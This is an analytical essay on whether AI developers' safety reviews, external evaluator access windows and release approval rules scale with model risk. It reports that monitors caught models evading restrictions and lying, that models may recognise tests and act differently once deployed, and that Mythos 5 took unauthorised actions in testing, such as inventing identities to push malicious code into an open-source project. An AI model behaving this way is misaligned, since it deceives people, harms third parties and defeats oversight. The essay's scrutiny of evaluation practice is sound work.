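**The number of tests** matters most when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* per run, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's monitors found Mythos Preview or its earlier versions trying to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses, and being clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. For the same chance of seeing one example, a tester would need at least 30,000 runs for the first behaviour and 1.5 million for the second.

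OpenAI tested Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from its own staff. If each task counts as one run, a test of that size would almost certainly catch a problem that happens once in 10,000 runs, but would have only about a one in ten chance of catching one that happens twice in a million. With enough computers, a developer could run all these tests in a day or spread them over a month, and the chance of finding the problem would be the same. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic's 24-hour review used an unrealistic test, and running it more times would not have helped.

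### Whether a short review can be enough

Developers have a reasonable argument that automation makes long reviews less necessary. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in this programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run over nearly five months. If software can match months of human effort, a developer that uses it could find more than before in a shorter review, and falling review times would then be a sign of better tools.

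The argument works best for problems that are easy to recognise once someone has found them. An attack on a filter either gets the forbidden answer or it doesn't, so software can try thousands of attacks and keep the ones that work. The argument works less well when reviewers have to measure what people can do with a model's help.

In Anthropic's virus trial for Mythos Preview, for example, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours of working time over three days to write a plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders then looked for 18 kinds of mistake, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

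Participants in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors, fewer than those who used its successor. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, and Anthropic warns that differences in conditions may explain some of the results. If the extra day did help, a company that shortens its trials to save time could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Anthropic also had the model do the task alone five times. It made 4.0 fatal mistakes on average, about the same as the people it had helped, so automation can produce a decent estimate of how good the resulting plan will be. But automation can't measure how much the model improves a person's performance, which is the purpose of the trial. Anthropic's red-teaming also relied on more than a dozen biology experts, and the supply of such experts is limited.

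"Cannot be compressed" is too strong, though. Three days is not long, and a developer could recruit participants before the model is ready, have graders waiting, and run all the groups at once. But finding a problem, retraining the model to fix it, and testing the fix must happen in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Anthropic went through this cycle more than once with Mythos Preview. A developer that finds nothing wrong can skip the retraining and retesting, so a short review may mean that the model was fine or that nobody looked hard enough.

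A day of automated tests may be enough for a minor update. If a model might help with biological weapons, an outsider should ask whether the developer ran the slow tests that involve people, and whether it ran them on the version it released. The answers are better evidence of whether the review matched the risk than the total number of days.

### Delays with other causes

A release can also come late for reasons that have little to do with checking the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced several steps in November 2026 to slow the company down, including a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. He says the time is mainly for better protection of the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei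 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

The six-week delay happens to match Mythos Preview's 42 days, but it should not count as review time because the new model doesn't exist yet. The delay is evidence that safety concerns can change Anthropic's schedule.

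Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new advanced models for now. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. During such a pause, a model could pass all its tests in the first week and then wait months for a safety filter. The wait would be proportionate to the model's danger, but a longer wait would reflect the need for more protection rather than closer review.

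Governments can cause delays too. According to AI Futures Notes, the US government used export controls to delay deployment of Claude Fable. Counting those days as review time would credit Anthropic with a delay the government imposed. For Astra, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, which suggests that the company made the decision itself.

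Ordinary product problems can also delay a release, such as a shortage of computers to run the model or a bug in the app. Safety features can cause product problems too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it wanted, and planned to keep adjusting them afterwards. Making those adjustments first would have delayed the release without anyone learning more about the model's dangers.

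Astra's delay is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. The 28 days are the time from a finding to the release, and OpenAI might have originally planned to release the model after one week or after four. Outsiders should count days as review only if the developer names a test it ran on those days. For Astra, that would include days spent building and running the new hacking test, but not days spent moving other projects to safer computers. Developers rarely date individual tests, so this rule will usually give a range rather than a single number.

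### Fixed waiting periods

Setting a minimum wait in advance can protect a review from commercial pressure. Amodei wants a law to include a waiting period before developers can use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal as 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It applies to capabilities research inside the company, so Anthropic could still release a model to customers before the wait ends.

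Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, thinks such waits could usefully slow AI progress. He estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very fast progress, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, whereas the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are median results from a highly uncertain model. They also concern the speed of progress rather than the quality of review, and a company could obey the rule without running any tests during the wait.

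A uniform minimum also makes it harder to see whether a developer reviews riskier models for longer. Suppose that, without a minimum, a careful developer would review four models for 2, 5, 12 and 30 days, from least to most dangerous. If it must wait at least 14 days each time, outsiders see 14, 14, 14 and 30. A careless developer that spends one day reviewing each model would appear to take 14 days each time. The two developers look identical on the first three models, although only the careful one adjusts its reviews to the risk.

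Recommended testing times could have a similar effect. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Astra's 28 days included exactly 20 working days. This may well be a coincidence, and OpenAI spent part of that time on security. But if developers start to treat 20 business days as the standard, many reviews will take about that long regardless of the danger, and their lengths will differ less.

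Fixed waits can still give some evidence of whether review is proportionate to risk if they don't apply to every model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would at least separate those from routine updates, although that difference would come from the rule and not from the developer's judgement. It would be more informative if a company or an agency lengthened the wait for one model and published the date and the test result that led to the extension, because outsiders could then see review time respond to danger.

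## How long external evaluators get, and with what access

Developers and evaluators have published more figures on external testing time than on any other indicator. Most of these figures measure access windows, the periods during which an outside evaluator can use a model before its release. If developers review riskier models more closely, they should give evaluators longer windows or deeper access for those models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees in principle and considers third-party assessments "particularly valuable" for models that are near or have reached a capability threshold.

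### The published windows

miclchen's list of testing times runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and quotes a system card or an evaluator's report for almost every figure. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it, so exact figures should be checked against the original sources. The table below uses that list and adds Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. The last column converts each testing time into approximate working days.

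| Developer | Release | Evaluator | Window before release | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months, as a group | Unclear |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 8 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or "three weeks" | 11 or 15 |
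| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | A week or less | 5 at most |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
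| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unclear |

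The seemingly long access period in the GPT-4o row applies to a whole group of testers. OpenAI gave them various snapshots of the model from early March 2024 and launched it on 13 May, but did not state how long any one tester had. The table ends before the two releases that rated highest on the stakes scale, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Comparisons of testing time are safest within a single evaluator, because each evaluator looks for different things. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from five working days for o1-preview to 15 for GPT-5 eleven months later, then fell to 10 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI had about five working days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks, which is closer to AISI's recent experience than to METR's.

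METR got its longest window, three weeks, for GPT-5. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI explained that it was treating the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The long window is only weak support for the proportionality claim, because METR mostly studies how well models carry out technical work on their own, and so did little to check the risk behind the rating. Microsoft's red team also spent several weeks on GPT-5, with more than 70 experts, though miclchen points out that Microsoft is not an independent tester because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

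### Why one window can have several lengths

OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR worked for 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. OpenAI may have counted only working days, since three weeks contain 15, or METR may have included time for analysis after its access ended. The difference affects comparisons with later models, because METR got about a third more working time for GPT-5 than for o3 if the 15 days were calendar days, and the same amount if they were working days.

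Sources also differ on how long external evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI received it on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released it on 29 September. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says in its main text that external evaluators had one week, and in a footnote that AISI and Apollo had less than a week. Both fit the dates, because seven days passed between access and launch, and testers had to finish before launch for their results to be useful.

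The time between an evaluator getting a model and its launch is longer than the time spent testing. METR got o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped its evaluations on 9 September, and OpenAI launched the model on 12 September. That is nine days before launch, but six days of testing. The last three days may still have been useful, since the developer needs time to read the results and act on them.

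Even during the testing period, evaluators may not be able to work at full speed. Axios reported that they often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. If four organisations share a connection equally for eight days, each can do only as much testing as it could have done alone in two. An evaluator that hears about a model only when access begins may also have staff committed elsewhere. Anthropic described its arrangement with outside testers for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

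Evaluators can also lose time when the developer changes the model. Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another two days later. An evaluator that has to repeat its tests on each new checkpoint could have only a few days of a two-week window left for the final one.

Sometimes evaluators don't get to test the version that users receive. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a more serious case. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But AISI, a capable government tester that had worked on the model before launch, could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. The public therefore had to rely on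 OpenAI's word for the fix.

A longer window could make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version evaluators received no longer resembles the released one. Developers could give evaluators a long window on an early checkpoint and a few days at the end to repeat the most important tests. An outsider who saw only the total number of days could not tell whether they had done this.

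### Three kinds of access

Charnock and colleagues separate access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

**Model access** is black-box if evaluators can only send requests to the model and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. Black-box access can still cover useful variants of the model, such as one without harmlessness training. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets evaluators retrain it on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change the model's internal activity and retrain it in any way they choose.

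**Model information** covers the training data, the tools and instructions the released model will have, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer that discloses very little about its results might only confirm whether they agree with the evaluator's. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance. A developer that discloses a lot would hand over full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

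The paper combines these with **time** to form three access levels, which its authors match to different kinds of release:

| Level | Might suit | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Minor updates and low-risk models | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Significant jumps in capability | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

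This applies the proportionality claim to external testing, and nearly all of the difference between levels is in the depth of access. Someone who counted only days would see no difference between a minor update and a large jump. The paper is not entirely consistent about time. It says that AL1 evaluators have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones and that AL2 evaluators can do both, but it gives the two levels the same minimum.

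Matching access to the size of the jump could also let a developer offer AL1 for a dangerous model such as Mythos 5 by describing it as a small update to Mythos Preview. The paper partly avoids this by recommending that companies consider a model's risk when they choose a level. It would be clearer to set a minimum depth for any model above a given danger threshold, then add to it for a large jump.

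As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The authors think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, and parts of it already exist. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

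### How three days can beat twenty

Suppose a model chooses a forbidden command over a permitted one once in every 10,000 tries. An evaluator has 20 working days and can only send the model requests, up to 1,000 a day. Over 20,000 tries, the evaluator has an 86% chance of seeing the forbidden command at least once, but should expect to see it only about twice, which is too few times to estimate the rate well.

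A second evaluator has three days but can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, including those it did not choose. If the choice between commands comes down to one word, this evaluator can read the 1 in 10,000 probability from a single run and spend the remaining time checking thousands of other situations.

Log-probabilities help less on long tasks. A model working for hours makes many choices and can break a rule in many ways, so no single probability tells the evaluator how likely a violation is. If the model reasons before it acts, the probability also depends on that reasoning, and the evaluator has to sample it many times. Log-probabilities still make the estimates more precise, but they can't replace most of the testing.

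Removing refusals can save even more time. Astra, for example, wrote far fewer proof-of-concept exploits with its default settings than in the less restricted version offered to vetted defenders. An evaluator with only the default version for a month would have learned mostly about Astra's refusals. With the less restricted version, the evaluator could have started measuring Astra's hacking ability on the first day.

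More time may not help at all if a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, because more tests of the kind it recognises would only give more reassuring results. Apollo Research (2026) argues that such a model could appear harmless to evaluators and act differently once in use, and that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including white-box access. This would let them examine the model's internal activity, where they might find signs that it recognises the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that Apollo, METR and CAISI currently lack both the time and the access for rigorous testing, and recommends standard access arrangements for independent evaluators.

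METR's work on Mythos 5.1 is the best recent example of information making up for limited time. METR had 10 business days, a third less than for GPT-5. It could send the model requests and read its reasoning, and Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, and let it interview a member of the team that tracks AI research ability. METR based its assessment mainly on this material and supplemented it with its own tests.

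Those tests covered open-ended research, conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Mythos 5.1 did very well in the contest but remained below expert level on the other two. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had noticed the same weaknesses.

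Anthropic's disclosure was valuable because METR could not have run 212 benchmarks in 10 days, but it also made METR's conclusion depend heavily on figures from the company under review. METR stated that it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had used one further source it couldn't disclose. On the access scale, METR had black-box access to the model and well above AL1's minimum for information, but only half of AL1's time.

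### When Apollo declined to give a verdict

Extra information is less useful to an evaluator who has no time to read it, and deeper access won't help much if the right test doesn't exist yet. Apollo lacked the tests it needed for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model 12 days after giving Apollo the first checkpoint, and Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and decided not to provide a formal assessment.

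A table of access windows does not show that Apollo never reached a formal conclusion. Apollo could appear in it as one more external evaluator, with a longer gap between first access and launch than AISI had for Opus 4.5. For each window, an outsider should therefore record whether the evaluator finished its work and was willing to give a judgement.

Apollo's decision also shows that evaluators sometimes put their limits on record, even though they depend on developers for access. To its credit, Anthropic reported the refusal in its own system card. But the lack of an assessment from Apollo did not delay the model's release.

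AISI also got less time, with three working days for Opus 4.6 compared with eight days for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so AISI could presumably reuse many of its tests. That could justify a shorter window if the new model was only slightly different, but another evaluator judged that new experiments were needed, which makes the shorter window harder to justify.

### The 20-day benchmark

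In July 2025, the EU's Code of Practice set a benchmark of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, evaluators often need at least that long for a narrower category, "substantially novel systems". AEF-1's wording fits the proportionality claim better because it ties the time to how different the model is from earlier ones.

The argument for 20 days is that it gives evaluators time to build tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tools and will often find only the obvious problems.

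None of the windows that the table converts into working days reaches the 20-day benchmark. GPT-5 comes closest, because METR first had access exactly 20 working days before the launch, but it worked on the model for about 15 of them. METR had 10 working days with Mythos 5.1, and AISI had 3 with Opus 4.6. GPT-4o's red-teamers may have had more than 20 days, but only if individual testers kept access for most of the period.

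These cases are not necessarily violations, because several of the releases came before the Code, and its wording, "appropriate for most systemic risks", leaves room for exceptions. Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe the 20 days as a requirement but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. Still, if 20 days is appropriate for most evaluations, it is odd that none of these evaluators clearly got that long, including for models that their developers considered unusually capable.

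The shortfall bears on whether external testing is sufficient, while proportionality depends on how the windows differ between releases.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time AISI was absent from Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. Anthropic considered the model better at hacking than any it had previously released, so by a simple count, AISI's testing time fell to zero as the risk increased.

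Keeping the model from AISI before release meant losing more than a few days of testing. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that by September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and internal security information. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. AISI can still test a model after its release, but by then users already depend on whatever safeguards it has.

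The reason may have been political. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

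This request probably explains Mythos 5.1, though that is unconfirmed. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the company declined to comment. Anthropic had announced that only certain US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to expand access. A senior US official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model". But AISI had tested Mythos 5, which the US government had also reviewed, and it helped test Astra, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US officials had finished with those models sooner, or they applied the policy less consistently than the senior official suggested.

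The request had wider effects. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to the companies' new models. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), some people in Britain feared that Washington alone would review the most advanced models.

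The US government has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies can now give AISI early access without going against the administration, so if a later model reaches AISI late or not at all, outsiders will have more reason to attribute that to the developer.

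A missing AISI testing window is weak evidence of how carefully the developers of the September releases wanted to check their models. If the US government tested the models first, total government testing may not have fallen. But METR's 10 days with Mythos 5.1 did not replace AISI's work, because METR studied the automation of AI research, while AISI has particular experience with hacking and safeguards.

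### Why developers limit access

Developers have security reasons to restrict outside testers' access. A tester with deep access could leak details of the model's design or weaknesses in its filters, or misuse a version without safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, since a test loses much of its value if the developer has seen it in advance.

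The model can also cause harm during the test. Ticong reports that when AISI tested models with internet access and without hacking safeguards, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some external hacking evaluations, and tightened containment and monitoring.

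Security concerns grow with a model's abilities, so a developer may restrict outside testers most when its model is most dangerous, which complicates the proportionality claim. An outsider who sees that testers had little time can't easily tell whether the developer was protecting security or avoiding scrutiny. One clue is whether it offered a safer alternative. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators study some of a model's internals through a controlled connection, so that its weights never leave the developer's servers, or having them work on site. Other industries already give auditors temporary accounts and access to only the information they need.

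Staff time is limited too. Employees have to set up access, answer evaluators' questions and supervise the work, and they may be busiest in the weeks before a major launch. A company can appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, and an agreed standard would save the company from negotiating the terms each time.

Release schedules are the least convincing reason for short evaluation windows. A short window helps a company meet its launch date, which Charnock and colleagues list as a benefit to developers. But a company that keeps the date fixed when a model looks dangerous is giving its schedule priority over the risk. The people who complained to the Financial Times about OpenAI's "just days" of testing blamed competition.

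Longer windows would not solve everything, because new tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. An evaluator with 20 days but no money for new tests might spend the time running old ones. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks that short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from a system in which developers give access voluntarily.

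### Evaluators inside the company

During 2026, developers began moving towards having outside evaluators work inside the company instead of waiting for a finished model. By September, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and internal use, when the model may already be able to cause harm, and could prepare tests before the final checkpoint exists. That preparation would have helped with a model like Opus 4.6.

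Apollo Research makes a similar case for letting outsiders review a company's training. Developers don't want to publish sensitive details, and the public has little reason to trust a conclusion without them. An independent reviewer could see the details and publish only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but says a specialist organisation could study training at several companies to see how models learn to scheme. It thinks this will work only if such reviews become normal practice, because a single cooperative company would not provide enough work to sustain the expertise.

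Embedded evaluators may find it harder to stay independent. They would work beside the people whose decisions they assess, and would probably depend on the company for computing power and permission to publish. Under Apollo's proposal, the public would also have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. The conclusion would be more reassuring if the reviewer had published unwelcome findings before, and if the company couldn't remove the reviewer for publishing them.

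The length of the access window would also lose most of its value as a measure, as it already has for AISI's continuous testing of OpenAI's safeguards. Outsiders would instead need to know how many of the evaluator's staff worked on each model and which internal systems they could see. If staffing and access increased for the more dangerous models, that would be better evidence of proportionality than any access window published so far.

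## Who must approve a release

An outside evaluator can find a serious problem and still have no power to stop a release. That power belongs to whoever must give sign-off, or formal approval. Developers publish their sign-off rules, so outsiders can find this indicator more easily than the others, but a rule only shows who was supposed to approve a release.

To compare developers' approval rules, an outsider needs to know who decides on a release, who can block it, what evidence they must see, and whether any of this changes with risk. If two people must both agree, either can block a release, but an adviser whom the decision-maker can overrule cannot. The evidence matters because an approver may see full test results or only a one-page summary.

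A developer can reasonably make its rules stricter for dangerous models by requiring a more senior or more independent approver. It can also reasonably keep the same approver and require more safeguards before that person may agree to the release.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic (2026) writes in its log of changes to its RSP that risk governance "should be proportional, iterative, and exportable". Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions to develop or release a model, but Anthropic does not define "relevant".

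Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve its Risk Reports. Specialists draft the report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The two approvers then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for Anthropic's plans. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the Board.

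If both must approve, either can block a release, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear, so the person who approves a release may also decide what the rules require for it. As a partial check, staff can report suspected violations, and at least one Board member receives any report about the officer's conduct.

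The chief executive's signature on a Risk Report is hard to connect to a particular release because Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, after the 15 July cut-off for the August report. The next report is due between November and February, so the model could be in public use for five months before a Risk Report covers it.

The separate analysis required for a significantly more capable public model should appear sooner. Anthropic must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets out approval steps for Risk Reports but none for these shorter analyses. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss whether important internal deployments since the last one still seem reasonable. This review may improve later decisions, but by then staff will have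 been using the models for months.

### When Anthropic's Board must agree

The Board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other developers' models already create so much. In these cases, Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

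Under this rule, who must approve depends on the argument the company makes, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Suppose Anthropic has two equally dangerous models. For one, it concludes that its safeguards keep the risk low, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report. For the other, it admits that the risk across the industry is high but argues that a competitor has already released a model just as dangerous, so the Board and the Trust must approve as well.

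The second case should be treated differently because a company can use "someone else would do it anyway" to justify almost anything, so people with less interest in the launch should check the argument. But management keeps the decision if it concludes that the risk is low, which gives it a reason to reach that conclusion. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Claude Mythos Preview, its most alarming model of the spring, were low, so a rule like this would presumably not have required the Board to approve the release.

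Anthropic's commitment to delay also depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise no longer applies if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. The same model could therefore face a stricter standard one month than the next, depending on what a competitor has built.

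### When outsiders must review the report

Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". It must also get one if the Trust requests it.

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, and the automation of AI research is probably one of the reasons. Doubling means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing. Two such years have the effect of an 81-fold increase,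 so doubled progress would have to achieve about that much in a single year.

In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools only kept progress at its usual speed while other sources of progress slowed. It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling this out under an earlier version was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like.

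Anthropic would not have to get a review for a model that could help design a new biological weapon, or for one that could break into most of the world's computers, unless the model could also automate AI research. This would be true however much of the report Anthropic withheld.

A report is significantly redacted if it omits so much important information that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board and the Trust can each make this finding. Linking review to redaction is sensible because outsiders can check a full report themselves, although they don't have to.

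The Trust has had the power to request a review since April 2026. This power is more useful for proportionality because it doesn't depend on management's view of the model. The Trust could already use it to request a review of a model with dangerous hacking abilities. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. However, these reviews can be private, so outsiders may not learn how often the Trust requests them or for which models.

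Reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their review can therefore end after the Board and the Trust finish theirs, although Anthropic hopes to have the reviewers finish first. The reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

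### OpenAI's advisory group and leadership

The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews OpenAI's models, consists of "internal safety leaders" from across the company, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 framework, for every covered model, staff send the group a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards that would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

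The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations. The Board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The group therefore can't block a release if the leadership disagrees, but it can ask for more testing, and that power may matter more for scrutiny. OpenAI wants the group to try to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This avoids wasted work but could discourage the group from asking for a slow, expensive test. The group can consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

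High and Critical models have the same approver. But for Critical models, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI both writes that standard and judges whether it has met it.

OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. At Anthropic, a report that makes this argument goes to the Board. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. None of these conditions requires approval from someone more senior. The announcement could be a good check because outsiders can object, but OpenAI doesn't have to make it before the release.

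### The missing rewrite

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach and would change the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that outside organisations would be involved. OpenAI released Astra under the old framework 16 days after its statement.

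No successor appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI has published several related documents, which makes its current rules harder to follow. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers legal requirements and overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but may define catastrophic risk differently. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training.

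The most recent description, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Board committee oversees them. If the group checks only the riskier decisions, that would be a good example of proportionate review, but outsiders can't tell from the word "may" which decisions it checks.

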